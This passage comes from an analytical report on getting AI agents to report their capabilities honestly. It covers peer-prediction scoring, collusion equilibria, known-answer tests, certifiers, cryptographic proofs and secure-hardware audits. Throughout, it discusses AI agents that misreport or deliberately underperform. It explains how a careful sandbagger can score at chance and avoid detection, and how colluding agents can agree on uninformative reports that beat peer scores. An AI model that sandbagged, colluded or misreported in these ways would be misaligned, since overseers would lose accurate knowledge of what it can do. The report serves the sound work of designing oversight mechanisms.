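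Some influence may remain, for example because an evaluator sees parts of A's proposal in the finished work. Della Penna proves that honest reporting is still best for A if

*γ* > *D* + 2*Lε*.

Here *γ* is how much more A would earn by being honest than by lying if its report had no influence on the verdict. *D* is how much A could gain from the planner's decision itself, such as the value of winning the job. *L* is how strongly the payment depends on the verdict, and *ε* is how much A's report can change the probabilities of different verdicts. If *γ* is 10, *L* is 50 and *ε* is 0.04, the last term is 4, so honesty is guaranteed to be A's best choice only if *D* is less than 6.

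The planner can make *D* less important by raising all payments that depend on the verdict. But this increases *γ* and *L* in the same proportion, so higher payments can't make up for an evaluator that the agent can easily influence.

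## Using agents' reports about each other

The planner can't pay agents for success if it can't check the result in time. For example, if A and B each review a patch for rare faults, those faults may not appear for years. The planner can still compare the two reviews. Because both agents looked at the same patch, A's review is evidence about B's, and the planner can pay A according to how well A's review predicts B's.

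### Scoring one review against another

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed such a payment for people who rate products and called it *peer prediction*. To apply their numbers to patches, suppose half of all patches are good, and a reviewer forms a good impression of 85% of good patches and 45% of poor ones, or 65% of all patches.

Paying A for agreeing with B gives A a reason to misreport a bad impression. If A forms a bad impression, the patch is probably poor, but B still has a 54% chance of forming a good impression, so A would say "good" to match B.

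Miller and colleagues instead turn A's report into a forecast of B's. The planner treats "bad" as a forecast that B will say "good" with probability 54%, and "good" as a forecast of 71%. It then scores the forecast with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to the honest probability. Under the logarithmic rule, A's score is the logarithm of the probability its forecast gave to B's actual report. If B is honest and A has a bad impression, A's expected score is −0.69 for saying "bad" and −0.76 for saying "good". The planner can add a constant so that A doesn't lose money, and A only has to trust the planner's arithmetic.

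Agents have little incentive to do the review. An agent that says "good" without looking has an expected score of −0.66, while one that reviews every patch honestly averages −0.63. If a review costs 10 cents of computing, reviewing pays only if each point is worth more than about $4.15.

A reviewer that knows too much about the other is a harder problem. Suppose A finds a subtle fault that it expects B to miss. In this example, A does better by saying "good" whenever it thinks B is more than 63% likely to say "good". Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on a review panel where an economist can guess what the computer scientists will think. They suggest asking for each such opinion separately, so that the score includes all the useful information.

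The planner also needs to know the probabilities. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this requirement by asking each respondent to also predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of reviewers call a patch unsafe and the average prediction was 20%, "unsafe" scores well even though most reviewers disagree. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Reviewers who saw a fault expect more "unsafe" answers than those who didn't, so the average prediction tends to be too low for an opinion that people really hold.

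### When agents' types are correlated

The same idea can get agents to report their types. Suppose that both agents are strong on half of all jobs, and that on the other half exactly one of them is weak, with A and B equally likely to be the weak one. Each agent knows only its own type:

| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A is strong | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A is weak | 1/4 | 0 |

A strong agent believes that the other is strong with probability (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. A weak agent is certain that the other is strong.

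Now suppose a strong agent could gain 2 by claiming to be weak, perhaps because weak agents get easier targets. The planner could fine both agents whenever both say "weak". Two honest agents would never pay this fine, but a strong agent that lies while the other is honest would pay it one time in three, so any fine above 6 removes the gain from lying.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean used side bets like this in a result on auctions from the 1980s. If bidders' values are correlated, a seller can usually earn as much on average as if it knew every value. Each bidder gets a bet on the other bids that, on average, breaks even if the bidder is honest and loses money otherwise, so the seller doesn't have to leave bidders a profit to keep them honest. The result requires that a bidder's beliefs about the other bidders at one value are not a mixture of the beliefs it would have at other values.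 Bidders must also be indifferent to risk and able to pay large losses.

Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, using the probabilities in the table. In the planner's terms, the planner wants both agents to go ahead with a job only if both are strong, but each agent gains 1 from going ahead whatever its type. The planner treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and gives it a quadratic score:

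2 × (probability given to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities).

A report of "strong" is a forecast of 2/3 and 1/3, whose squares add up to 5/9. It scores 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 if the other agent says "strong" and 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 if the other says "weak". A report of "weak" is a forecast of 1 and 0, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1 or 0 − 1 = −1. If the other agent is honest, the expected scores are:

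| True type | Honest report | False report | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (type H) | 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Weak (type L) | 1 | 7/9 | 2/9 |

The gain is the same for both types because a false report always lowers the expected score by the squared distance between the two forecasts, here (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9.

A weak agent still gains 1 by saying "strong", because both agents then go ahead. The planner could outweigh this gain by multiplying the scores by more than 4.5. Bergemann and colleagues instead deduct 1 from the reward of any agent that goes ahead, so only the score influences the report. An unlimited penalty stops agents from departing from the plan.

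### What the general result assumes

Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can implement any plan that assigns agents only actions they can take. In general, the planner deducts whatever an agent of the reported type would gain from the plan. An agent that lies about its preferences may still come out ahead, by at most *M*. If *δ* is the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of any two types, multiplying the scores by *M*/*δ* is enough to deter every lie. Some of the proof's assumptions are hard to meet with present systems.

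**Different types have different beliefs about the other agents.** If strong and weak agents have the same beliefs about B, their honest forecasts are identical and no score can distinguish them. Small differences are enough in theory but require very large rewards. If the two types' beliefs differ by one percentage point, *δ* is 0.0002, and deterring a gain of 1 requires a multiplier of 5,000. Language models whose estimates of their own success barely vary from task to task are unlikely to have sharply different beliefs about a partner. Bergemann and colleagues say that nobody knows whether current agents hold sophisticated beliefs about each other's beliefs.

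**The planner knows what each type believes.** The agents can disagree with the planner and with each other, as long as the planner knows how they disagree. In the example, honesty is best for a strong agent only if it puts the other's chance of being strong below 5/6. A strong agent that is too optimistic and puts that chance at 90% would score better by calling itself weak. The planner could estimate from past jobs how often both agents are strong. But the models tested earlier were often wrong about their own success rates, so their beliefs about a partner may not match the record either.

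Bergemann and colleagues argue that rewards for AI agents can be free and unlimited, because increasing a number used in training costs nothing. This doesn't help a planner that hires agents from other firms, because those firms want money and can go bankrupt. It is also unclear whether a model would respond proportionally to a reward 5,000 times larger, especially after training.

Assuming that agents can make any report does no harm. It allows weak agents to claim to be strong even where a test would stop them, so it only adds to the lies that the scores have to deter.

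The rewards may also depend on the agents' actions and on the true state of the world. The planner in the example never needs to observe the true state, but in other cases it might, and then the method no longer avoids the need to check.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer prediction on language models by scoring their answers to questions, including 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning. The experiments show whether the method can detect bad answers. They didn't ask models what they could do, so they don't show whether the method would get an agent to report its capability honestly.

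Their method gets the probabilities from another language model, which they call the expert. A language model can give a probability to any text, because it predicts text piece by piece. The expert first estimates how likely B's answer is, and then estimates it again after reading A's answer. A's score is

log Pr(B's answer, given A's answer) − log Pr(B's answer).

If reading A's answer doubles the probability of B's answer, A scores log 2, or about 0.69. Each model's final score combines its scores against all the participants.

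The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 fields and hid the correct answers from the scoring procedure. In the training experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 false answers to make it deceptive. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer score. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller. Training recovered less accuracy when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly.

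In another test, Qiu and colleagues ran two copies of a model, told one to answer honestly and the other to deceive, and checked which one scored higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The table averages the results over six participant models:

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher (average) | Range across participants |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 70% | 54–80% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 73% | 67–80% |
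| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 58–79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 44–70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 66–81% |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 53–67% |

Qiu and colleagues argue that peer prediction resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the participants. They explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and an honest answer then helps it more than a deceptive one. In their main experiments, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. However, the averages in their table don't consistently follow expert size. The two 7-billion-parameter experts differ by 12 points, and the 3-billion-parameter one did worst. A planner would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose a good expert, as the researchers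 recommend.

The scores also give some information about capability. Llama models with more parameters generally scored higher, and across fields, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, peer scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for a direct judge of that size. A planner that ranked agents by peer score could therefore put them in the wrong order in some fields.

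The method's theory first assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately optimal without this assumption if there are enough participants and experts with a representative range of beliefs. Suppose there are four possible answers, no answer changes the probability of another by a factor of more than about 1.65, and the models' own probabilities differ by no more than the same factor. Their formula then requires about 720 participants and 720 experts to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Smaller groups may work well, as some did in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

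### Agreeing on a false report

So far, each agent has assumed that the other is honest. If A and B instead say "good" about every patch in the example, each scores −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 for honest reviewers. Neither can gain by switching to "bad", which would score −0.62. Always saying "good" is therefore an equilibrium, and it requires no reviewing.

The example from Bergemann and colleagues has the same weakness in a milder form:

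| How the agents report | A's average score | B's average score | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honestly | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes |
| Both ignore their types and say "strong" five times in six, at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes |
| A always says "strong", B always says "weak" | 0.11 | 1.00 | yes |
| Both always say "strong" | 0.78 | 0.78 | no |

The agents score exactly as well with random reports as with honest ones. Both would score higher if they always said "strong", and the planner would then send them ahead on every job, including the half that one of them can't do. In a single round, each could gain by switching to "weak". But if they meet repeatedly and go back to honest reports once either switches, they can keep up the false reports as long as each values a point in the next round at two thirds or more of a point now.

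In the scheme that Qiu and colleagues use, no equilibrium gives the models a higher score than honesty if they all share the same prior beliefs. Their experiments show that a dishonest group is still a danger. When the group was four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and the expert was Mistral-7B, one deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three scored above them. When the expert was the much smaller SmolLM-360M, the honest copies scored higher with two deceptive copies in the group, and the results were mixed with three.

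Miller and colleagues suggest funding each reviewer's score from another reviewer's payment, which requires at least three reviewers. The payments then add up to zero, so the whole group can't earn more by agreeing to lie. However, honest reviewers also earn zero on average, so a group that always says "good" still saves the effort of reviewing. They also suggest choosing at random, after all the reports are in, whose report each reviewer is scored against. This makes it harder for two members of a large group to help each other, but doesn't stop an agreement that includes everyone.

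**Comparing several tasks.** A planner with many patches can detect reports that don't depend on the work by comparing reports across patches. *Multi-task* peer prediction began with a method that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013. In a simple version, A earns a point if it agrees with B about the same patch and loses a point if its report on one patch matches B's report on a different one. Honest reviewers in the example agree about the same patch 62.5% of the time and match on different patches 54.5% of the time, so they average 0.08 points. Agents that always say "good" match every time in both comparisons, so they average zero.

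*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this approach to more than two possible reports. Under its mechanism, agents earn at least as much by all reporting honestly as they would in any other equilibrium, and strictly more than they would by reporting without doing the work. A planner that doesn't know the probabilities can estimate them from reports on many tasks, though the guarantees are then slightly weaker. Some later mechanisms make honesty each agent's best choice whatever the others do. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes one that pays agents for the mutual information between their reports, which is how much one report reduces uncertainty about the other.

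These guarantees assume that an agent's report depends only on its private impression of the task, but agents that can see the patch could base their reports on something else. Suppose A and B both say "good" if the patch has an even number of lines and "bad" if it has an odd number. They always agree about the same patch, and their reports on different patches match about half the time, so they average 0.5, six times as much as honest reviewers. Their reports vary from patch to patch like real reviews, but contain no information about quality.

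### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model might use the same irrelevant cue without having arranged to, and they may also make the same honest mistakes. If B's impression of every patch were identical to A's, honest reviewers would average 0.455 under the multi-task score instead of 0.08, although each would still be right only 70% of the time. The planner could easily mistake the higher score for better reviewing. The agents would still have a reason to report honestly, but the second review would add no information.

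Copies also have correlated capabilities. In the extreme case, A and B are always either both strong or both weak, so each agent knows its partner's strength from its own. Under the quadratic score, an agent that lies alone then gets −1 instead of 1, and this loss of 2 is nine times the loss in the earlier example. But if both always say "strong", they each get 1, the same as for honesty. When capabilities are closely correlated, the score therefore heavily penalizes a copy that lies alone but not copies that lie together, and copies with the same instructions are likely to do the same thing.

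Using different models makes it harder for agents to coordinate lies, but it may also weaken the correlation that the scores depend on. Qiu and colleagues tested mixed groups from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, and again found that weaker experts resisted deception better. So the method seems to work for reasons beyond honest copies of a model writing similar answers. However, the deceptive models in these tests didn't coordinate their answers, and all the participants were small by current standards.

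### Checking some of the work

The planner can avoid most of these problems if it can check even a few patches. Suppose it tests one patch in ten thoroughly, and the agents can't tell in advance which one. For a tested patch, it pays a reviewer *K* for a correct report and charges *K* for a wrong one. Honest reviewers are right 70% of the time, so they earn 0.4*K* on average per tested patch. Agents that always say "good" or count lines are right half the time and earn nothing on average. If a review costs 10 cents, honest reviewing is profitable when *K* is above $2.50, and the agents can't gain by agreeing on a rule that ignores quality.

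Paying peer scores on the other nine patches would make this worse. At $1 a point, the line-counting agents would earn 50 cents on each untested patch and honest reviewers 8 cents. *K* would then have to be about $12 to make honest reviewing worthwhile. A planner that can check a random sample may therefore do better to pay only for the checked reports, and to use peer scores only where it can't check any.

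## Testing and certifying capability claims

The planner can test A instead of relying on its claims. Mittal suggests that a buyer send each new agent a task whose answer the buyer already knows before trusting it with real work. This adds at most one call for each new agent and kind of task. But one result is weak evidence, and a failure is harder to interpret than a pass.

### What a pass and a failure show

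If A repairs a difficult fault without cheating, the repair sets a lower bound on its capability. Bergemann and colleagues rely on this kind of hard evidence in their verification order.

A failed test does not set an upper bound on an agent's capability. Agent A may be unable to repair the fault, or it may have had bad luck, poor instructions or no reason to try. The planner can repeat the test to reduce the effect of luck, and it can try other prompts and tools. Results can depend heavily on the set-up, as they did for GPT-5.2 in *MarketBench*.

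Lack of effort is the hardest cause of a low score to rule out, because a strong agent that spoils some of its correct answers at random can produce the same results as a weak one. Testers can detect this only when the agent does it clumsily, such as by getting every question wrong. An agent that guessed at 40 multiple-choice questions with four options each would get them all wrong about once in 100,000 tries, so a score of zero suggests that the agent knows many of the answers or that the grader is broken. A more careful agent would aim for about ten correct answers, the score expected from guessing.

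### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the planner wants to hire agents that are right 90% of the time and reject agents that are right 60% of the time. An agent with success rate *p* gets ten independent tasks all right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>. That is 0.006 for the 60% agent and 0.35 for the 90% agent, so requiring a perfect score would reject nearly all the weak agents but also about two thirds of the good ones.

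| Score needed to pass | 60% agent passes | 90% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.6% | 35% |
| 9 of 10 | 4.6% | 74% |
| 8 of 10 | 17% | 93% |
| 24 of 30 | 1.7% | 97% |

With ten tasks, the planner can accept more good agents only by accepting more weak ones. A longer test improves both figures.

The value of a pass also depends on who applies. Suppose good agents succeed at 90% of tasks, weak agents succeed at 60%, and passing requires at least eight successes in ten tasks. If half of all applicants are good, 85% of those that pass are good, but if only one applicant in twenty is good, the figure is 23%.

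Verifying a claim of high accuracy takes a long test. An agent that is right 74% of the time will get ten tasks out of ten right about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on ten tasks is weak evidence for a claim of 95% accuracy. To rule out success rates below 95% with the same confidence, the planner would need 59 correct answers in a row. Even an agent that is right 99% of the time would fail that test about 45% of the time.

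These figures assume that the tasks resemble the real work and are independent, so ten versions of the same fault count as closer to one task than to ten.

### Whom to check

Thorough tests use a lot of resources, so the planner may not want to check every agent. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) finds the best rule for a principal that has one job to give and can't use payments or fines. Every agent wants the job, and the principal can spend resources to learn exactly how valuable a given agent would be.

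The principal chooses a *favoured agent* and a threshold in advance. An agent's net claim is the value it claims to offer minus the cost of checking it. If no other agent's net claim is above the threshold, the principal hires the favoured agent without checking it. Otherwise the principal checks whichever agent has the highest net claim, and hires it if the claim is true.

Suppose a repair is worth 10, a check costs 0.80, and A and B are each equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 100%. The planner favours A, hiring it without a check unless B claims a success rate above 40%.

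The 40% comes from comparing two options. Hiring A unchecked is worth 5 on average. If B's success rate is exactly 40%, its work is worth 4, and the better of the two agents is worth 5.80 on average. Paying 0.80 for a check leaves 5, so the planner is indifferent. In general, the cut-off *s* for a favoured agent with value *t* and checking cost *c* solves

E(*t*) = E(max{*t*, *s*}) − *c*,

where E stands for the average. The threshold for net claims is *s* − *c*, which is 3.20 here.

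| Method | Value of the repair minus checking costs, on average |
|---|---|
| Hire A without asking | 5.00 |
| Always check the agent with the higher claim | 5.87 |
| Favour A, and check only if B claims more than 40% | 6.08 |
| Know both success rates for free | 6.67 |

No agent gains by lying under this rule. If B claims less than 40%, A gets the job whatever A says. If B claims more, the planner checks the higher claim, so an agent can't win the job by exaggerating.

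The best agent to favour is the one with the highest *s* − *c*. Other things being equal, an agent is more likely to be favoured if it has a higher checking cost, is more likely to be good, or is more predictable. If A's checking cost were 1.25 instead of 0.80, the planner would still favour A, and B would have to claim more than 45.5% to trigger a check. A favoured agent may still rarely get the job. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, it does so slightly more than 1% of the time, because its rival nearly always beats the threshold.

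The rule depends on checks that reveal an agent's exact ability, which a ten-task test can't do. It also depends on agents knowing their own ability, because an overconfident B would fail the check and lose a job it might have deserved. The planner must stick to the rule as well. Once it expects honest claims, it could save the 0.80 by skipping the check, but agents that foresaw this would start to exaggerate. The planner also needs to know how likely different abilities are, although *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) extends the approach to planners that don't.

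Sometimes the planner can check a claim only after the job is done. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this case when the planner can impose only a limited penalty for a false claim. With many agents, the best rule shortlists every agent that claims to be above a threshold, adds a fraction of the others, and picks from the shortlist at random. Giving weaker agents a chance makes honesty more attractive to them. If the penalty cancels half the value of the job, for example, a weak agent will lie unless an honest claim gives it at least half a strong agent's chance of being picked.

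### Certificates from third parties

If a hundred buyers each test A, they pay for much the same test a hundred times. An independent certifier could instead test A once and issue a signed statement of the result, called an *attestation*. In Mittal's example, an agent publishes a success rate of about 91%, along with the name, size and date of the benchmark used to measure it. The agent also lists its model version, states that accuracy falls on inputs longer than about 8,000 tokens, and gives the claim a 30-day expiry.

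Because a supplier might bribe the certifier, Mittal wants certifiers to publish the whole signed transcript of a public test, including the random seed, so that anyone can repeat it. The repeat may not match exactly, because a language model's results can change with the software routines that run it and with the number of requests a server handles at once (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). An auditor would have to compare average scores instead of individual answers.

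Certifiers would also record every attestation in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Mittal takes this idea from Certificate Transparency, a system that publishes the certificates issued by the authorities that vouch for websites. Publishing them made misconduct by those authorities easier to detect.

A certifier could also post a bond that it loses if an audit contradicts its results. In the earlier market example, a weak provider gained up to 4.50 per job by passing for a strong one. Over 1,000 jobs it could gain up to 4,500, which it could share with a corrupt certifier. If auditors repeat one test in twenty, the bond must be more than 90,000 to make the fraud unprofitable.

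Buyers can also judge certifiers by how well the agents they rate perform. If a certifier gives a 90% rating to an agent that succeeds on only 60% of jobs, the agent has a 62% chance of failing at least four of its next ten. An agent that really succeeds 90% of the time would do this badly only about 1% of the time. But as Mittal concedes, a corrupt certifier profits until buyers have seen enough failures to judge it.

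A public log also won't expose a biased choice of tests. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks has a 97% chance of scoring at least eight out of ten on at least one of twenty different ten-task tests, and it could then present a genuine certificate for that test alone. Certifiers could prevent this by announcing each test in the log before they run it. Buyers who trust no certifier can still run their own tests, though they lose the saving from relying on certificates.

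### Cryptographic proofs of test results

Outsiders can't repeat a test on a model that its developer keeps secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The developer then proves that a model with this hash gave each answer on the test. A further proof can combine the answers into a score while keeping the individual answers private. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including language models.

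To build such a proof, the developer rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations over whole numbers and shows that it has values satisfying them all. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one of the main techniques, *sumcheck*, which lets a verifier check a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms in *n* short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and a developer who claimed a false sum will almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. Checking a proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation, but producing one takes far more.

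Published costs vary enormously:

| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama-3 8B | 150 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 0.009 s |

The zkLLM figure comes from Xia and colleagues, the zkPyTorch figure from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and the other two from Solberg, who built Sable. FlashProve is Anthropic's system. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table shows only rough orders of magnitude. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token.

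With Sable, proving an answer takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it, and a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. A test of 500 such requests would cost $32 and keep one graphics processor (GPU) busy for 13 hours. Software repairs require more tokens. Gemini 3 Pro Preview processed about 56,000 per task in *MarketBench*, more than three times the longest sequence Solberg measured.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs, and judged them far too expensive for the largest commercial models. That judgement is about proving every answer a service gives, and a single evaluation needs far fewer proofs.

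The latest systems also have limits. Sable replaces the model with a whole-number version, so its proof describes what buyers get only if the developer deploys that version. The whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's in 86% of positions on one set of texts, and whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token of the answer.

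A weaker guarantee can take much less time to produce. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider locks in every intermediate value of a calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals a small fraction of them for checking. In the same study, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a model with 7 billion parameters.

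### Audits inside secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that even the operating system can't read the environment's memory, and that the processor can sign a report of which software the environment loaded.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this hardware for evaluations. The developer submits an encrypted model and the auditor submits encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. Hiding the questions also makes it harder for the developer to train the model on them. The environment runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. Users can later run their own requests in a similar environment, which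 checks that the model has the same hash and signs each reply.

Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no secure environment | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

Most of the overhead comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to about five times with GPUs that support secure environments.

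An audit of the compressed model could understate what the full model can do. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51% of questions correctly and the uncompressed one 59%, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

Buyers also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack this kind of hardware. A developer could run the audit on hardware from several manufacturers so that buyers can choose which one to trust, but then a single compromised machine would be enough to leak the model.

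### What a verified score leaves open

Neither cryptography nor secure hardware can show that a model performed as well as it could. A proof that a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly is just as valid if the model could have answered 90. Schnabl and colleagues mention deliberate underperformance among the problems with current audits, but their protocol establishes only which model took which test and what it scored.

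A verified score also describes a model under test conditions, while agent A is a model with tools and instructions. If A searches the web or calls another company's model during a repair, the proof may not cover that part of the work.

A proof of the test also doesn't show whether the supplier later switches to a cheaper model. To detect a switch, South and colleagues suggest that buyers demand proofs for some later answers. The supplier delivers every answer immediately and produces a proof only when a buyer asks for one. If the supplier used a cheaper model for 10% of jobs, demanding proofs for 30 randomly chosen answers would have a 96% chance of catching it.

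### Reputation when the agent can change

A record of past jobs is easier to produce than a proof and covers the whole agent, including its tools. Mittal's scheme updates an agent's reputation after every job whose result a buyer can confirm, and lets agents with good reputations pass some of that reputation to others by vouching for them.

An agent's overall success rate can hide a recent decline. Suppose A has succeeded in 180 of 200 jobs when its supplier switches to a cheaper model that succeeds 60% of the time. If A then succeeds in 12 of the next 20 jobs, its overall success rate is still 87%. The planner would notice sooner if it looked only at the last 20 jobs and retested A after five or more failures. This rule would catch a drop to 60% in 95% of cases, and would raise a false alarm 4% of the time if nothing had changed. However, it would catch a drop to 85% only 17% of the time.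 Reliably detecting a drop that small takes about 250 jobs.

Mittal proposes that evidence should expire after a fixed time, and immediately if the supplier changes the model. A supplier may hide a change, so the second rule needs an independent way to detect one, such as random challenges that check the model's hash. Even then, the supplier could change A's tools or instructions without changing the hash.

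Many agents have too few results for any of these calculations. If A has done 100 jobs spread evenly over 20 kinds of work, the planner has five results for each kind. A new agent has none. Treating newcomers as unreliable protects established suppliers from better rivals, but treating them generously rewards suppliers that escape a bad record by changing their name. A supplier could also create many fake agents that vouch for each other. Mittal knows of no complete remedy, but known-answer tests give a newcomer a way to demonstrate its ability before it has a record.

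### How the methods compare

These methods are much better at catching agents that overstate their abilities than agents that understate them. An agent reveals that it has understated its abilities if it succeeds at something it had seemed unable to do, but a careful agent can avoid such successes both in tests and on the job.

| Method | Catches overstating? | Catches understating? | Catches change over time? |
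|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests | Yes, if they are long enough and the answers are secret | No | Only if the planner repeats them |
| Favoured-agent rule | Yes, if checks are accurate | No, it assumes that every agent wants the job | No |
| Third-party certificates | Yes, if the certifier is honest and chooses tests fairly | No | Only when they expire and the certifier tests again |
| Cryptographic proofs | Yes, if the supplier invents scores | No | Changed weights, if buyers also demand proofs of later answers |
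| Secure hardware | Yes, if the supplier invents scores and the hardware is sound | No | Changed weights, if the agent keeps running in the hardware |
| Reputation | Yes, after enough jobs with known results | Rarely | Large drops soon, small ones slowly |

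## Predicting what the agents will do together

Tests and certificates describe A and B separately, so a planner that uses the two agents together must also predict how well they will do as a team. The methods for this differ mainly in how much the planner must know about the agents beforehand.

### Combining success rates

The simplest method needs only each agent's success rate. If agents work in a chain where every step has to be right and their errors are independent, the chain's success rate is the product of the individual rates. Mittal uses this method to calculate that a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, is right 61% of the time.

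When agents work in parallel, the planner multiplies their failure rates instead. If A succeeds 50% of the time and B 80%, as in the auction examples, at least one repair works 90% of the time, provided their errors are independent.

The answers change a lot if the errors aren't independent:

| Arrangement | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors coincide as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
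| Chain of three agents, 85% each | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| A (50%) and B (80%) in parallel | 100% | 90% | 80% |

Shared errors make a chain succeed more often, because the failures fall on fewer jobs, but they make agents in parallel succeed less often, because A is then more likely to fail on the faults that B fails on. With the correlations that Sánchez found between models (0.43, or 0.21 after regrading), A and B together would repair 81% or 86% of faults, so adding A to B might raise the planner's repair rate by only one percentage point.

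Checks between steps can slow the decline in accuracy along a chain. In Mittal's simulation, a chain of five providers that are each right 55% of the time is right only 5% of the time. With providers that are each right 92% of the time, a chain of five would be right 66% of the time without checks, and 82% of the time if a check at each step caught half of the errors and someone corrected them.

The calculation for parallel agents also assumes that the planner can recognise a working repair. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested teams in which three agents worked separately and a final step pasted their outputs together without comparing them. These teams succeeded on 37% of tasks on average, while a single agent succeeded on 47%. If three agents each had a 47% chance of success, independently of one another, at least one would be right 85%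 of the time. Each agent in the team had a smaller computing budget than the single agent, which explains part of the gap, but a team also gains little from producing a right answer if the final step doesn't select it.

### Solving the game

Multiplying success rates treats them as fixed, although agents may misreport their abilities or hold back. To allow for this, the planner can model the interaction as a Bayesian game and look for an equilibrium. However, a small change in the assumed beliefs can change the prediction completely.

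Under the shared-reward scheme described earlier, the agent that does the work gets an extra 0.2. If the other agent reports honestly, a weak agent gets 0.4 + 0.5*q* on average by admitting that it is weak and 0.5 + 0.2*q* by claiming to be strong, where *q* is the chance that an agent is strong. It therefore tells the truth when *q* is above one third. Just above that point, the planner gets a working repair 63% of the time. Just below it, both agents always say "strong", so the planner chooses between them at random and the rate drops to 50%. A planner that assumes the agents put *q* at 35% when they put it at 30% will wrongly expect honest reports.

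An agent's choice can also depend on what it thinks other agents believe. Suppose A and B each gain 1 if both complete their halves of a job, and each loses 0.6 by attempting its half. Both are capable, and A is 90% sure that B is. A planner that knows only this might predict that A will work, for an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. But suppose A also thinks that B puts A's chance of being capable at only 50%. B could then expect at most 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 from working, so A expects B to stay out and stays out too.

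In game theory, agent A's *belief hierarchy* consists of what A believes about agent B, what A believes about B's beliefs, and so on. A *universal type space* is a set that contains every hierarchy whose levels are consistent with one another. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed one in 1985, and Bergemann and colleagues build a version for AI agents. At the first level, an agent has beliefs about the task and about the other agents' available actions and preferences. Each further level adds beliefs about the others' beliefs at the level below. The planner can use this to describe any beliefs the agents might have, but still needs another way to find out which ones they hold. If the planner asks a language model what it thinks B thinks about A, the answer may change with the wording of the question.

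### Limits that hold whatever the agents know

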